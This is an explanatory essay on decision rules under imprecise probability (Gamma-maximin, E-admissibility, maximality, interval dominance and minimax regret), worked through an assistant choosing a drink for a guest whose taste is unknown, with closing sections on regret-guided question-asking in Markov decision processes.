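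Excluding extreme starting values isn't enough when the agent is learning a share. Vallinder proves this for a coin of unknown bias in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, and the same holds for guests. Suppose every distribution starts with a mean for θ between 0.01 and 0.99, and the log contains 500 tea-lovers and 500 coffee-lovers, with no errors. A distribution that starts with a mean of 0.9 and a strength of a million imaginary guests ends with a mean of 0.8996. Distributions with greater strength move even less, so the range still covers everything from 0.01 to 0.99. Bradley proposes capping the strength, and the largest strength allowed is then the *s* in Walley's formula. This works for coin tosses that everyone can see, but the imprecise Dirichlet model already has such a cap and still fails when guests make mistakes. An assistant that learns about shares from requests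 that may be mistaken therefore needs to limit both the strength and the extremes.

### Is it reasonable not to learn?

Some defenders of imprecise probability accept belief inertia. James Joyce argues, in a passage Vallinder quotes, that learning requires "prior views about how potential data should alter your beliefs", and that someone who knows nothing about a coin has no such views. Bradley agrees in the case of complete ignorance. The vacuous set includes distributions that make tails almost certain after heads, and an agent that can't dismiss these has no grounds for predicting anything from past tosses.

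This account fits the coin but not the guest who errs one time in ten. Under every distribution in the assistant's set, a request for tea multiplies the odds that the guest wants tea by nine. The assistant knows exactly how the evidence bears on the question, but its interval still doesn't move.

Vallinder thinks the problem is much more widespread than Joyce allows. Joyce wants the credal set to contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, because choosing a narrower set would go beyond the evidence. An agent with no evidence can rule out almost nothing, so it starts with the widest possible range for every claim that could be true or false. Vallinder argues that it then keeps that range unless its evidence proves or refutes the claim outright. Deferring to an expert doesn't help, because the agent is just as ignorant about who is an expert. The assistant also has to learn its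 error rate of one in ten, so it couldn't know that either.

Defenders reply that stubborn distributions are also a problem for single-distribution agents, and that whatever rules them out there will rule them out of a credal set. Vallinder answers that an agent with one stubborn distribution still gets closer to the truth over time, whereas an agent that has to include all of them never does. The objection is therefore to combining credal sets with Joyce's demand that the set include every distribution the evidence allows. Susanna Rinard concludes that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, places conditions on the set as a whole to rule out sets that prevent an agent from learning. Bradley objects that capping the strength of each distribution achieves the same result, and that an agent with Walley's set learns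 even though it starts from [0, 1].

The assistant could instead drop distributions that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose it discards any that gave the record less than a tenth of the probability that the best one gave it. After five requests for tea, this removes every starting value below about 0.1, and the lower end rises from 0 to 0.9998. But the result depends on whether the assistant checks all five requests together or one at a time. If it checks each request separately, it discards nothing, because even a distribution certain that she loves coffee gives each request one ninth of the best one's probability. Vallinder warns that a fixed threshold can also make the order of the evidence matter or leave the agent with no distributions.

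Bradley treats the choice of cap as a choice about how much risk of error an agent will accept to learn faster. Vallinder regards this kind of choice as a large concession, because a Bayesian with a single distribution can say the same about choosing a prior. A developer can still use a credal set to check whether the choice matters, by seeing whether the assistant would serve the same drink with caps of 0.01 and 0.0001.

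## Which actions do maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin allow?

An assistant has to choose a drink to serve even when the drinks' ranges of expected utility overlap. Suppose the evidence only narrows *p*, the probability that today's guest is a tea-lover, to the range 0.25 to 0.75. As before, tea has an expected utility of *p*, coffee 1 − *p* and water 0.4. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) use the same numbers for three bets and show that maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin each allow a different set of them.

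### The rules applied to tea, coffee and water

Write *E*<sub>p</sub>(*a*) for the expected utility of action *a* under the distribution *p*, and *K* for the credal set. Gamma-maximin picks the action with the highest lower expectation:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \min_{p\in K}E_p(a)$$

Gamma-maximin is named after the Greek letter Γ, which many authors use for the credal set. Under this rule, the assistant serves water, which is worth 0.4, because tea and coffee might each be worth as little as 0.25. The best-known defence of the rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), which derives it from axioms about preference.

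Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). The E stands for expectation. The rule allows an action if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best one available:

$$\exists\, p\in K\;\;\forall b:\quad E_p(a)\ge E_p(b)$$

Tea is best when *p* is 0.5 or more, coffee is best when *p* is 0.5 or less, and water is never best. E-admissibility therefore allows tea and coffee but not water.

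Maximality is the rule in Peter Walley's 1991 book, though others had studied it earlier under different names. It rejects an action only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. An action therefore survives if

$$\forall b\;\;\exists\, p\in K:\quad E_p(a)\ge E_p(b)$$

Water is better than tea when *p* is below 0.4, and better than coffee when *p* is above 0.6. Neither tea nor coffee is better than water across the whole range of *p*, so maximality allows all three.

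The last two formulas differ only in the order of "for every *b*" and "there is a *p*", as Bradley (2015) points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. Maximality requires an action to be at least as good as each alternative under some distribution, which can differ between alternatives, whereas E-admissibility requires the same distribution for all of them. If we think of the credal set as a committee, E-admissibility allows every member's favourites, and maximality excludes only the actions that all members rank below the same alternative.

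If the assistant's evidence narrows *p* to between 0.41 and 0.59, the three rules no longer disagree about water. They all reject it, because tea and coffee are both worth more than 0.4 for every *p* in that range.

With a wide interval, however, the choice of rule matters a great deal. In this example, maximality permits the assistant to serve water, which is the careful choice, and Gamma-maximin requires it. E-admissibility rules it out however little the assistant knows, because it allows only actions that an agent with a single distribution from the set could also choose. Under E-admissibility, the assistant doesn't have to name a *p*, but its ignorance can't make it more careful.

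### Adding a coin flip

The assistant could also toss a fair coin, serving tea on heads and coffee on tails. The flip's expected utility is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. That is 0.1 more than water's under every distribution, so maximality now rejects water. Gamma-maximin switches to the coin flip, because each drink on its own has a lower expectation below 0.5. E-admissibility also allows the flip, since at *p* = 0.5 it ties with tea and coffee for the highest expected utility.

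| Rule | Tea, coffee and water | With the coin flip added |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Water | Coin flip |
| E-admissibility | Tea, coffee | Tea, coffee, coin flip |
| Maximality | Tea, coffee, water | Tea, coffee, coin flip |

The coin needn't be fair. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane observe in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that any chance of tea between 0.4 and 0.6 will do. With a chance of 0.55, a tea-lover gets an expected value of 0.55 and a coffee-lover gets 0.45. Both are better than water, so the assistant can prefer the coin to water without any view about *p*.

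The pattern follows from a theorem that David Pearce proved in 1984. If no distribution makes an action best, then some random mixture of the other actions does better in every state. Suppose the assistant picks a mixture to gain as much as it can over water, while an opponent picks *p* to keep that gain small. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the outcome is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent goes first, its best choice is *p* = 0.5, where the assistant still gains 0.1 by serving tea or coffee. So if the assistant goes first, some mixture must gain it at least 0.1 whatever *p* the opponent picks, and the coin flip is that mixture.

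The same reasoning explains Walley's result that maximality and E-admissibility allow the same actions if every mixture of the actions is on the menu and the credal set is convex and includes its boundary. The two rules also agree whenever there are only two actions. If tea isn't worse than water at every *p* in the credal set, it is at least as good at some *p*, and with no other alternatives it is best there. Schervish and colleagues extend Walley's result to credal sets that leave out their whole boundary, if the menu consists of finitely many actions and their mixtures. They also show that the result fails for one set that includes only part of its boundary.

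The coin flip may not be available. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that randomised options are. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, objects that menus with such options are the exception, and that if people could always randomise, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. A program can easily generate a random number, but the guest may mind. If learning that a coin decided her drink lowers her utility by more than 0.1, the flip no longer beats water. The assistant must also stick to the result, even when the coin lands on heads and it has to serve tea, which has a lower expectation of 0.25.

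### Six options and a fourth rule

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a larger example that shows more differences between the rules. It involves six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. He includes a fourth rule, interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its range of expected values lies entirely below that of another option.

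| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
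| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Option 4 fails every test because even its highest expected value is below 2.35, the lowest expected value of option 5. Option 6 survives interval dominance because its highest expected value, 2.78, is above 2.35. But maximality rejects option 6 because option 1's expected value is at least 0.02 higher at every possible chance of heads. Interval dominance doesn't take this into account, since it compares only the ends of the ranges.

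Option 5 corresponds to water. Option 2 is better than option 5 when the chance of heads is below about 0.41, and option 3 is better than option 5 when it is above 0.35. So at least one of them always beats option 5, but neither does so for every chance of heads. Choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 yields 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 from option 5.

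Troffaes proves that every Gamma-maximin action and every E-admissible action passes maximality, and that every action that passes maximality also passes interval dominance. A Gamma-maximin action needn't be E-admissible, as water and option 5 show. Gamma-maximax, the optimistic counterpart of Gamma-maximin, always picks an E-admissible action because it picks the one with the highest upper expectation, which is option 2 here.

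When learning shrinks the credal set, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can only rule out actions they previously allowed, but Gamma-maximin can switch to an action it previously rejected. For example, if the assistant learns that *p* is at least 0.5, Gamma-maximin switches from water to tea.

An agent may want to know how firmly E-admissibility supports each option. Option 3 is best when the chance of heads is between 0.4 and two thirds, which covers about 63 per cent of the interval, while option 1 is best over only the top 8 per cent. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) propose such measures in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. The measures are informative, but an agent that used them to pick the option with the widest support would give equal stretches of the interval equal weight. Its choice could then depend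 on how someone described the problem, as it does when the agent averages over the set.

### How much computing the rules need

With finitely many states and linear constraints on the probabilities, an agent can find a lower expectation by linear programming, a standard method for minimizing or maximizing a linear expression. According to *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021), Gamma-maximin takes *k* linear programs for *k* actions, and interval dominance takes 2*k* − 1. Maximality can require one for every ordered pair of actions, or *k*² − *k* in all.

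E-admissibility needs only *k* programs, but each has more constraints. Each program checks whether some distribution in the set makes its action at least as good as all its rivals at once. Water fails this test because *p* would have to be at most 0.4 for water to match tea and at least 0.6 for it to match coffee.

| Rule | Programs for 3 actions | Programs for 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | 3 | 1,000 |
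| Interval dominance | 5 | 1,999 |
| E-admissibility | 3 (larger) | 1,000 (larger) |
| Maximality | 6 | 999,000 |

Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first as a filter that takes little computation, because any action it rejects would also fail maximality and E-admissibility. Nakharutai and colleagues reduce the computation further by giving the programs good starting points and stopping them early. In their simulations, this helped when the agent's beliefs consisted of fairly few judgements, but not when there were far more judgements than actions or states.

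Randomising makes Gamma-maximin easier to compute. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, find its best mixture with a single linear program. Finding every E-admissible mixture can take as many as *k*! programs, though usually far fewer. This doesn't matter for an assistant choosing among three drinks, but it matters more for an agent choosing among whole plans, because the number of plans multiplies with every step. Troffaes notes that dynamic programming, which saves a lot of computation by building long plans out of shorter ones, can't be used with interval dominance, and he prefers maximality or E-admissibility for such problems.

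### The case for maximality and the case for E-admissibility

When the assistant can't randomise, these two rules disagree about water because they differ on whether comparing actions in pairs is enough. If the menu has only tea and water, E-admissibility allows both, because water is better when *p* is below 0.4. It also allows both if the menu has only coffee and water, but it rejects water if the menu has all three drinks. Which drinks it allows from the full menu therefore can't be worked out from which it allows in each pair.

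Bradley counts this against E-admissibility. If a diner may choose steak when the only alternative is fish, and also when the only alternative is chicken, steak should still be a reasonable choice when all three are on the menu. Maximality always meets this condition, which Bradley calls union consistency.

Levi doesn't think breaking it is irrational. The agent has no one true probability, so it can allow water when the only other option is tea without having judged water best according to such a probability. Levi's view is the more convincing one in the drinks example. Water is better than tea only if the guest probably loves coffee. Water is therefore a reasonable way to avoid a likely mistake when coffee isn't available, but when it is, the assistant should serve coffee for the same reason.

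Levi also complains that maximality ignores how good the options are. He compares two sets of bets. Rescaled, they match the drinks example with *p* anywhere from 0 to 1 and water worth 0.45 in one case and 0.55 in the other. Water is the best drink at 0.55 if *p* is close to one half, but it is never the best at 0.45. E-admissibility therefore allows water only at 0.55, whereas maximality allows it at both values. Maximality would allow water at any value above 0, even 0.01, because *p* might be lower than that and so might 1 − *p*. Under complete ignorance, then, maximality gives an assistant very little guidance.

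The other main argument for E-admissibility is that a mixture can beat an action that maximality allows, as the coin flip beats water. Bradley replies that an agent has no reason to care whether an option it doesn't have would beat its choice. This seems right, because the flip is irrelevant unless the assistant has a coin, and in that case the flip is one of its options and maximality rejects water anyway. Levi's complaint about the value of water is more serious because it doesn't depend on a coin.

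Maximality has a practical advantage when the menu is incomplete. If the assistant has overlooked the coffee in the cupboard, E-admissibility allows water until someone points the coffee out. Under maximality, a newly discovered option rules out water only if it is better than water under every distribution. Mistakes are also easier to prove under maximality, because a developer only has to find one such option.

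Jansen and colleagues propose a compromise in which an action may rely on different distributions against different rivals, but only if the distributions are close together. Water needs a *p* of at most 0.4 against tea and at least 0.6 against coffee, so the rule allows it only if the developer tolerates a gap of 0.2. A tolerance of zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough tolerance gives maximality. The difficulty is that someone has to choose the tolerance.

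The rules also differ in how much of the agent's belief they use. Suppose one colleague puts *p* at 0.25 and another at 0.75, and the assistant keeps just these two opinions instead of the whole interval. Maximality allows the same actions for both sets, because an action that beats another at both ends also beats it everywhere in between. If water is worth 0.6, it is the best drink for values of *p* near the middle of the interval, but neither colleague would choose it, since each expects 0.75 from a favourite drink. A rule that allows only actions that are best under some distribution in the set therefore allows water for the interval but not for the pair. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any two different sets of distributions, there is a menu from which this rule allows different actions. An assistant that keeps a non-convex set to preserve its colleagues' agreement that two tastes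 are independent therefore needs a rule of this kind, though Levi's own version requires convex sets.

### Choosing from what remains

Maximality and E-admissibility usually leave several actions. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that an analyst who wants a single figure from these rules must add a convention for selecting among the remaining actions. An assistant that has to pour one drink also needs such a convention.

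Levi permits, but doesn't require, an agent to choose the E-admissible action with the highest lower expectation. Suppose an assistant uses this tie-breaker to choose between tea and water. Both are E-admissible, and it serves water because water's lower expectation is 0.4 and tea's is 0.25. If someone then adds coffee to the menu, water is no longer E-admissible, and tea and coffee tie at 0.25, so the assistant may serve tea. Oddly, adding coffee has moved it from water to tea. This can't happen under E-admissibility alone, because an action allowed on a longer menu is still allowed when other options are removed. Bradley regards E-admissibility combined with the tie-breaker as worse than either rule alone, while Levi accepts the pattern as a result of the agent having no complete ranking to reveal.

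If the agent uses the same tie-breaker with maximality, it makes the same choices as a Gamma-maximin agent and has the same weaknesses. This is because the action with the highest lower expectation always passes maximality.

### What Gamma-maximin gives up

Gamma-maximin ranks every action, so it rarely leaves the agent undecided. However, it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that an agent who prefers one action to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third action in the same proportion.

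The assistant's choices in the drinks example violate it. The assistant prefers water to tea because water has a lower expectation of 0.4 and tea has one of 0.25. Now suppose the assistant chooses a drink and then a fair coin is tossed. The guest gets the chosen drink on heads and coffee on tails. Choosing tea gives an expectation of 0.5 whatever *p* is. Choosing water gives 0.2 + 0.5(1 − *p*), which can be as low as 0.325. The assistant now prefers tea, although its choice matters only on heads, where the options are the same tea and water as before.

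The preference reverses because tea and coffee hedge each other, since whenever one is wrong for the guest, the other is right. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom only for mixtures with something whose value is certain, such as water, which can't act as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally ranked actions is at least as good as either. They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms, along with the usual ones on complete and consistent ranking, if and only if it ranks actions by their lower expectation over some closed, convex set of distributions. Such an agent can bet on Ellsberg's urn as most people do.

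Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy independence but do not give a complete ranking of actions. The table compares the three rules on these two properties and the others that Levi, Bradley, and Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss.

| Property | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every pair of actions | Yes | No | No |
| Satisfies independence | No | Yes | Yes |
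| An allowed action stays allowed on a shorter menu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An action allowed on two menus is allowed when they merge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding mixtures never rules out an allowed action | No | Yes | No |

Losing independence matters most when an agent makes a plan and then carries it out in stages. Even for a single drink, Gamma-maximin needs the guests' utility scales to share a zero as well as a unit. Maximality and E-admissibility need only the common unit, because they use the differences in expected utility between actions under each distribution.

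### Complete ignorance and the worst case

With the vacuous credal set, the lower expectation of an action is the utility of its worst outcome, so Gamma-maximin becomes Abraham Wald's maximin rule. Tea and coffee both have a worst-case utility of 0, so the assistant serves water, and would even if water were worth only 0.01.

Bradley has a similar example with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss is heads. The other, slightly changed from Bradley's version, pays a penny for certain and another £1 if the next ten tosses are all heads. If the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50 pence and the second about 1.1 pence. Gamma-maximin still picks the second, because the coin might never land on heads. E-admissibility and maximality also allow the second bet, so an agent using them avoids the mistake only if something else leads it to choose the first.

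People who use Gamma-maximin try to keep the credal set small. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to neural network predictions, combined with a measure that focuses on the largest losses. The credal set contains every distribution that explains similar training examples nearly as well as the best one, so it is small where such examples are plentiful and large where they are rare. In the paper's experiments, the method avoided catastrophic decisions, and average performance fell only slightly. If the threshold for "nearly as well" falls to zero, the set includes every distribution and the method reduces to Wald's rule.

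How quickly an agent stops being cautious depends on how it builds its set of probabilities. Suppose the log is evenly split between tea-lovers and coffee-lovers, and the assistant keeps every *p* under which the log is at least a tenth as probable as under the best-fitting *p*. With ten guests in the log, *p* ranges from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the assistant keeps serving water until the log has more than 112 guests. With Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model and *s* = 2, it would stop after about eight. Both methods are reasonable, but neither was designed for this particular decision.

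Utkin and Augustin consider pure pessimism excessive and use a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations, an idea they trace to Ellsberg. If the lower expectation has weight η and *p* lies between 0.25 and 0.75, tea scores 0.75 − 0.5η, and the assistant serves water only when η is above 0.7. With the vacuous set, the threshold is 0.6. Changing η adjusts the assistant's caution, but the guest never stated an η, so the developer has to decide how much risk to take with her drink.

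## Do the three rules treat an indifferent person differently from an unknown one?

The sweetening test works on an assistant's choices as well as on a guest's. With water off the menu and *p* again between 0.25 and 0.75, all three rules let the assistant pour either tea or coffee for the unknown guest, as they do for an indifferent one. The assistant then finds a biscuit worth 0.1 to any guest, which it can serve only with tea. For the indifferent guest, tea with a biscuit is worth 0.6 and coffee 0.5, so every rule requires the tea. If a rule also requires it for the unknown guest, we can't tell from the assistant's choice that it is guessing.

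### Gamma-maximin makes ignorance look like a tie

Under Gamma-maximin, tea and coffee both have a lower expectation of 0.25. The biscuit raises tea's to 0.35, so the assistant serves tea with the biscuit. A biscuit worth 0.001 would also have settled the choice, because Gamma-maximin ranks actions by a single number. If neither of two actions ranks above the other, they have the same number, and any improvement to one breaks the tie. Eliaz and Ok's test, which swaps tea for coffee on other menus, also indicates a tie, since drinks with the same number are interchangeable on every menu.

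Ignorance can even look like a preference. If *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the lower expectations are 0.3 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, so the assistant serves coffee. Adding the biscuit to the tea then makes the two lower expectations equal, just as it would for a guest known to like coffee slightly better.

Unlike the biscuit, a coin toss distinguishes the unknown guest from the indifferent one. For the unknown guest, tossing a fair coin to choose between the two drinks has a lower expectation of 0.5, and a Gamma-maximin assistant would give up to 0.25 of utility for the chance to toss it. For the indifferent guest, the toss is worth 0.5, the same as either drink, so the assistant would give up nothing.

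### Maximality and E-admissibility keep the difference

These two rules allow the same options on any menu of two. The advantage of tea with a biscuit over coffee is *p* + 0.1 − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 0.9, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.6. Coffee is still better whenever *p* is below 0.45, so both rules still allow it. They would rule coffee out only if the biscuit were worth more than 0.5.

| Menu | Indifferent guest, any rule | Unknown guest, Gamma-maximin | Unknown guest, E-admissibility | Unknown guest, maximality |
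|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Tea with a biscuit, coffee | Tea with a biscuit | Tea with a biscuit | Either | Either |
| Tea, coffee, coin flip | Any | Coin flip | Any | Any |
| Tea, coffee, water | Tea or coffee | Water | Tea or coffee | Any |

With E-admissibility, only the biscuit separates the two guests. With Gamma-maximin, the biscuit is the one addition that fails to separate them.

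The test doesn't distinguish a guest whose preferences are unknown from one who is torn. Suppose the assistant knows that a guest is torn between sleep and wakefulness, and that the weight she gives to sleep varies between 0.25 and 0.75. The advantage of tea with a biscuit again runs from −0.4 to 0.6, and coffee stays allowed. Ok and colleagues use different models for indecisive beliefs and indecisive tastes, but both give the same result on this menu. A developer who sees that coffee is still allowed after the biscuit is added to the tea can conclude that the assistant has no ranking, but can't tell whether asking the guest would give it one.

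If the program stores its credal set explicitly, the developer can read the interval. James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that we need facts about a person's state of mind, as well as her behaviour, to tell when her choices reveal what she wants. For the assistant, those facts are stored numbers. But the guest gets only the drink, so it still matters how the assistant chooses.

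Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The encyclopedia replies that representing this incomparability was one of the reasons for using imprecise probabilities. This is a fair defence of imprecise belief, but it doesn't help an assistant choose between two allowed drinks when it can serve only one.

### Four ways to finish the choice

The table shows how an assistant that uses maximality or E-admissibility would handle the choice between tea with a biscuit and plain coffee with each of four additional procedures.

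| Procedure | Indifferent guest | Unknown guest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo (here, coffee) | Switch to tea with a biscuit | Keep coffee |
| Apply Levi's security test | Tea with a biscuit | Tea with a biscuit |
| Toss a coin between allowed drinks | Tea with a biscuit, without a toss | Coffee half the time |
| Ask | Tea with a biscuit, without asking | Ask, then serve her favourite |

Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* drops completeness and adds an inertia assumption, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. With a credal set, the alternative must have a higher expected utility under every distribution. If the coffee machine is already on, coffee is the status quo, and the assistant serves it to the unknown guest whether or not the other drink comes with a biscuit. If the assistant knows that the guest is indifferent, it switches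 to the other drink when a biscuit is added. The procedure selects a single drink and still passes the sweetening test.

Inertia's weakness is that its result depends on the starting point. If the kettle had already been on, the same evidence would have led to tea. If the guest already has water, worth 0.4, the assistant leaves her with it, because neither tea nor coffee is better than water at every *p*. If she has nothing, worth 0, both drinks beat the status quo and the assistant still has to choose between them. Inertia makes most sense when the person already has something and would mind losing it. For a new guest, the status quo is whatever the developer chose as a default.

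Levi's security test picks the allowed action with the highest lower expectation. Schervish and colleagues describe his theory as lexicographic, meaning that E-admissibility comes first and security matters only among the actions that pass. Here the security test picks tea with a biscuit, with a lower expectation of 0.35, over coffee, at 0.25. This removes the difference between an indifferent guest and an unknown one that E-admissibility had kept. Any second test that picks the highest-scoring drink has this effect if the biscuit raises the score. The assistant can still tell the guest that coffee passed the first test.

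Tossing a coin between coffee and tea with a biscuit has an expected utility of 0.55 at every *p*. Always serving the tea has an expected utility between 0.35 and 0.85, depending on *p*, so tossing the coin improves the worst case but lowers the best case. The assistant gets this protection only if it actually tosses the coin. If it just serves the first drink on its list, it faces that drink's full range of expected utilities. Neither maximality nor E-admissibility ranks the coin above the drinks, so only an agent that also cares about the worst case would prefer the coin for this protection.

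Asking can get the unknown guest a better drink, whereas the other procedures only settle which one she gets. Suppose there is no biscuit and a question lowers her utility by *c*. If she answers truthfully, she gets 1 − *c*. Tea and coffee are each worth at most 0.75, so when *c* is below 0.25, asking is better than either drink under every distribution. Maximality and E-admissibility then require asking, which leaves no choice unsettled. For the indifferent guest, asking lowers her utility by *c* without any benefit.

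### Minimax regret

The main rival to the three rules compares each action with what the agent could have done had it known the truth. The regret of an action in a state is the highest utility available in that state minus the action's own utility:

$$\text{reg}(a,s)=\max_b u(b,s)-u(a,s)$$

Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2009. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the version for a credal set, in which the agent minimises the largest expected regret:

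$$\text{choose } a \text{ to minimise } \max_{p\in K}\sum_s p(s)\,\text{reg}(a,s)$$

| Drink | Regret with a tea-lover | Regret with a coffee-lover | Largest expected regret, *p* in [0.25, 0.75] | Largest expected regret, *p* in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Water | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The assistant serves water, as it does under Gamma-maximin. The two rules agree here because the right drink is worth 1 to both kinds of guest, so an action's regret is always 1 minus its utility.

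Gamma-maximin and minimax regret can recommend different choices when the utility of the best available outcome varies from state to state. Earlier, adding 5 to all of the tea-lover's utilities changed a Gamma-maximin assistant's choice from water to coffee. The same change leaves every regret unchanged, because regret depends only on differences in utility within a state. Minimax regret therefore needs the guests' utilities to share a unit but not a zero point, which is an advantage for an agent that has to guess other people's scales.

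Minimax regret also does better with Bradley's coin of unknown bias. Gamma-maximin chose the bet on ten heads in a row over the bet on the next toss because the former came with a guaranteed penny. Minimax regret picks the bet on the next toss because its expected regret is never more than a penny, while that of the other bet reaches about 69 pence when the chance of heads is about 0.77.

Minimax regret does no better than Gamma-maximin on the sweetening test. With only coffee and tea with a biscuit on the menu, the largest expected regret is 0.825 for coffee and 0.675 for the tea, so the assistant serves the tea. But 0.675 is also the most the assistant could expect to gain by learning the guest's taste before serving. For the indifferent guest, that maximum is 0.

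#### Weights that let an ignorant agent learn

Halpern and Leung also give each distribution in the set a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its expected regret by that weight. When evidence arrives, the agent updates each distribution as usual, multiplies its weight by the probability that distribution gave the evidence, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

This offers a way around belief inertia. Suppose the assistant starts with the vacuous credal set and equal weights, and a guest who names the wrong drink one time in ten asks for tea. The interval for *p* is still [0, 1]. But for a distribution that started at *p*, the weighted regret of serving tea is now

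$$\frac{0.1\,(1-p)}{0.9}$$

which is at most 1/9. The largest weighted regret is 0.6 for water and 1 for coffee, so a single request moves the assistant from water to tea. The distribution that was certain she loves coffee is still in the set, but it now has a weight of only 1/9.

When the assistant discarded distributions that predicted badly, the result depended on whether it checked requests together or one at a time. Weighting the distributions avoids this, because the probabilities multiply to the same product either way. Equal starting weights don't bring back the dependence on units and descriptions, because the rule takes a maximum over the set instead of an average.

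#### An option nobody chooses can change the choice

The usual objection to minimax regret is that an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the assistant knows nothing about the guest and finds a rare smoked tea, worth 1.5 to a tea-lover and −1 to a coffee-lover. The largest regrets become 1 for ordinary tea, 1.5 for coffee, 1.1 for water and 2 for the smoked tea. The assistant therefore switches from water to ordinary tea because the smoked tea is available, even though it doesn't serve the smoked tea.

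Denœux gives a similar example with investments. One stock has a largest regret of 26 and another 27, so minimax regret chooses the first. Adding a third stock, which pays 100 in one economic scenario and nothing in the other two, raises the first stock's largest regret to 30 and leaves the second's at 27. The rule now chooses the second stock, although the third is not a contender, with a largest regret of 49. Denœux considers this a convincing reason to reject minimax regret as a rule for rational choice under ignorance. He cites a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that, under some regularity assumptions, axioms forbidding such switches lead to rules that consider only each action's best and worst outcomes. Such rules would avoid this problem, but one that averages the best and worst outcomes would also treat tea and coffee as tied for an unknown guest, and a biscuit would break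 the tie.

The dependence on the menu is a practical risk for an assistant as well as a logical oddity. Anyone who can add options to the menu, such as a shop that supplies the drinks, could change which drink the assistant serves by adding one it would not serve.

### Letting regret choose the questions

Minimax regret has attracted most interest among people who build agents that ask questions. Under maximin, an ignorant assistant can work out that water guarantees 0.4, but not how much better it might do with more information. Water's largest regret, 0.6, is an upper limit on that improvement. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) gives this as the reason regret is a good guide to which questions to ask and maximin isn't.

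Their work concerns Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning in which an agent moves between states and each action in each state has a reward. The agent knows how the world works but knows only a range for each reward. It computes the policy (a rule for what to do in every state) with the smallest maximum regret, then asks whether some reward is at least as high as the midpoint of its range. Either answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the width of each range by how often that reward would come up under either its own policy or the rival policy that makes its regret largest.

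In the 2009 experiments, Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The agent needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. At the end, the ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range cut the total to 16 per cent, but regret fell more slowly because many of those answers did not affect what the agent should do. Regret-guided questions also led to better worst-case guarantees than questions chosen for a maximin agent, except at the very start.

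A second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The agent had asked about only 12 per cent of the combinations, compared with 68 per cent for an agent guided by maximin.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier later simulated a system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver, and it has to learn how bad delay is compared with prompting. About 12 questions cut the bound on its regret to 20 per cent of the starting level, and about 60 were enough to find the best policy. The questions go to the caregiver, so the system learns how bad the caregiver thinks an intrusive prompt is, which may differ from how bad it is for the patient.

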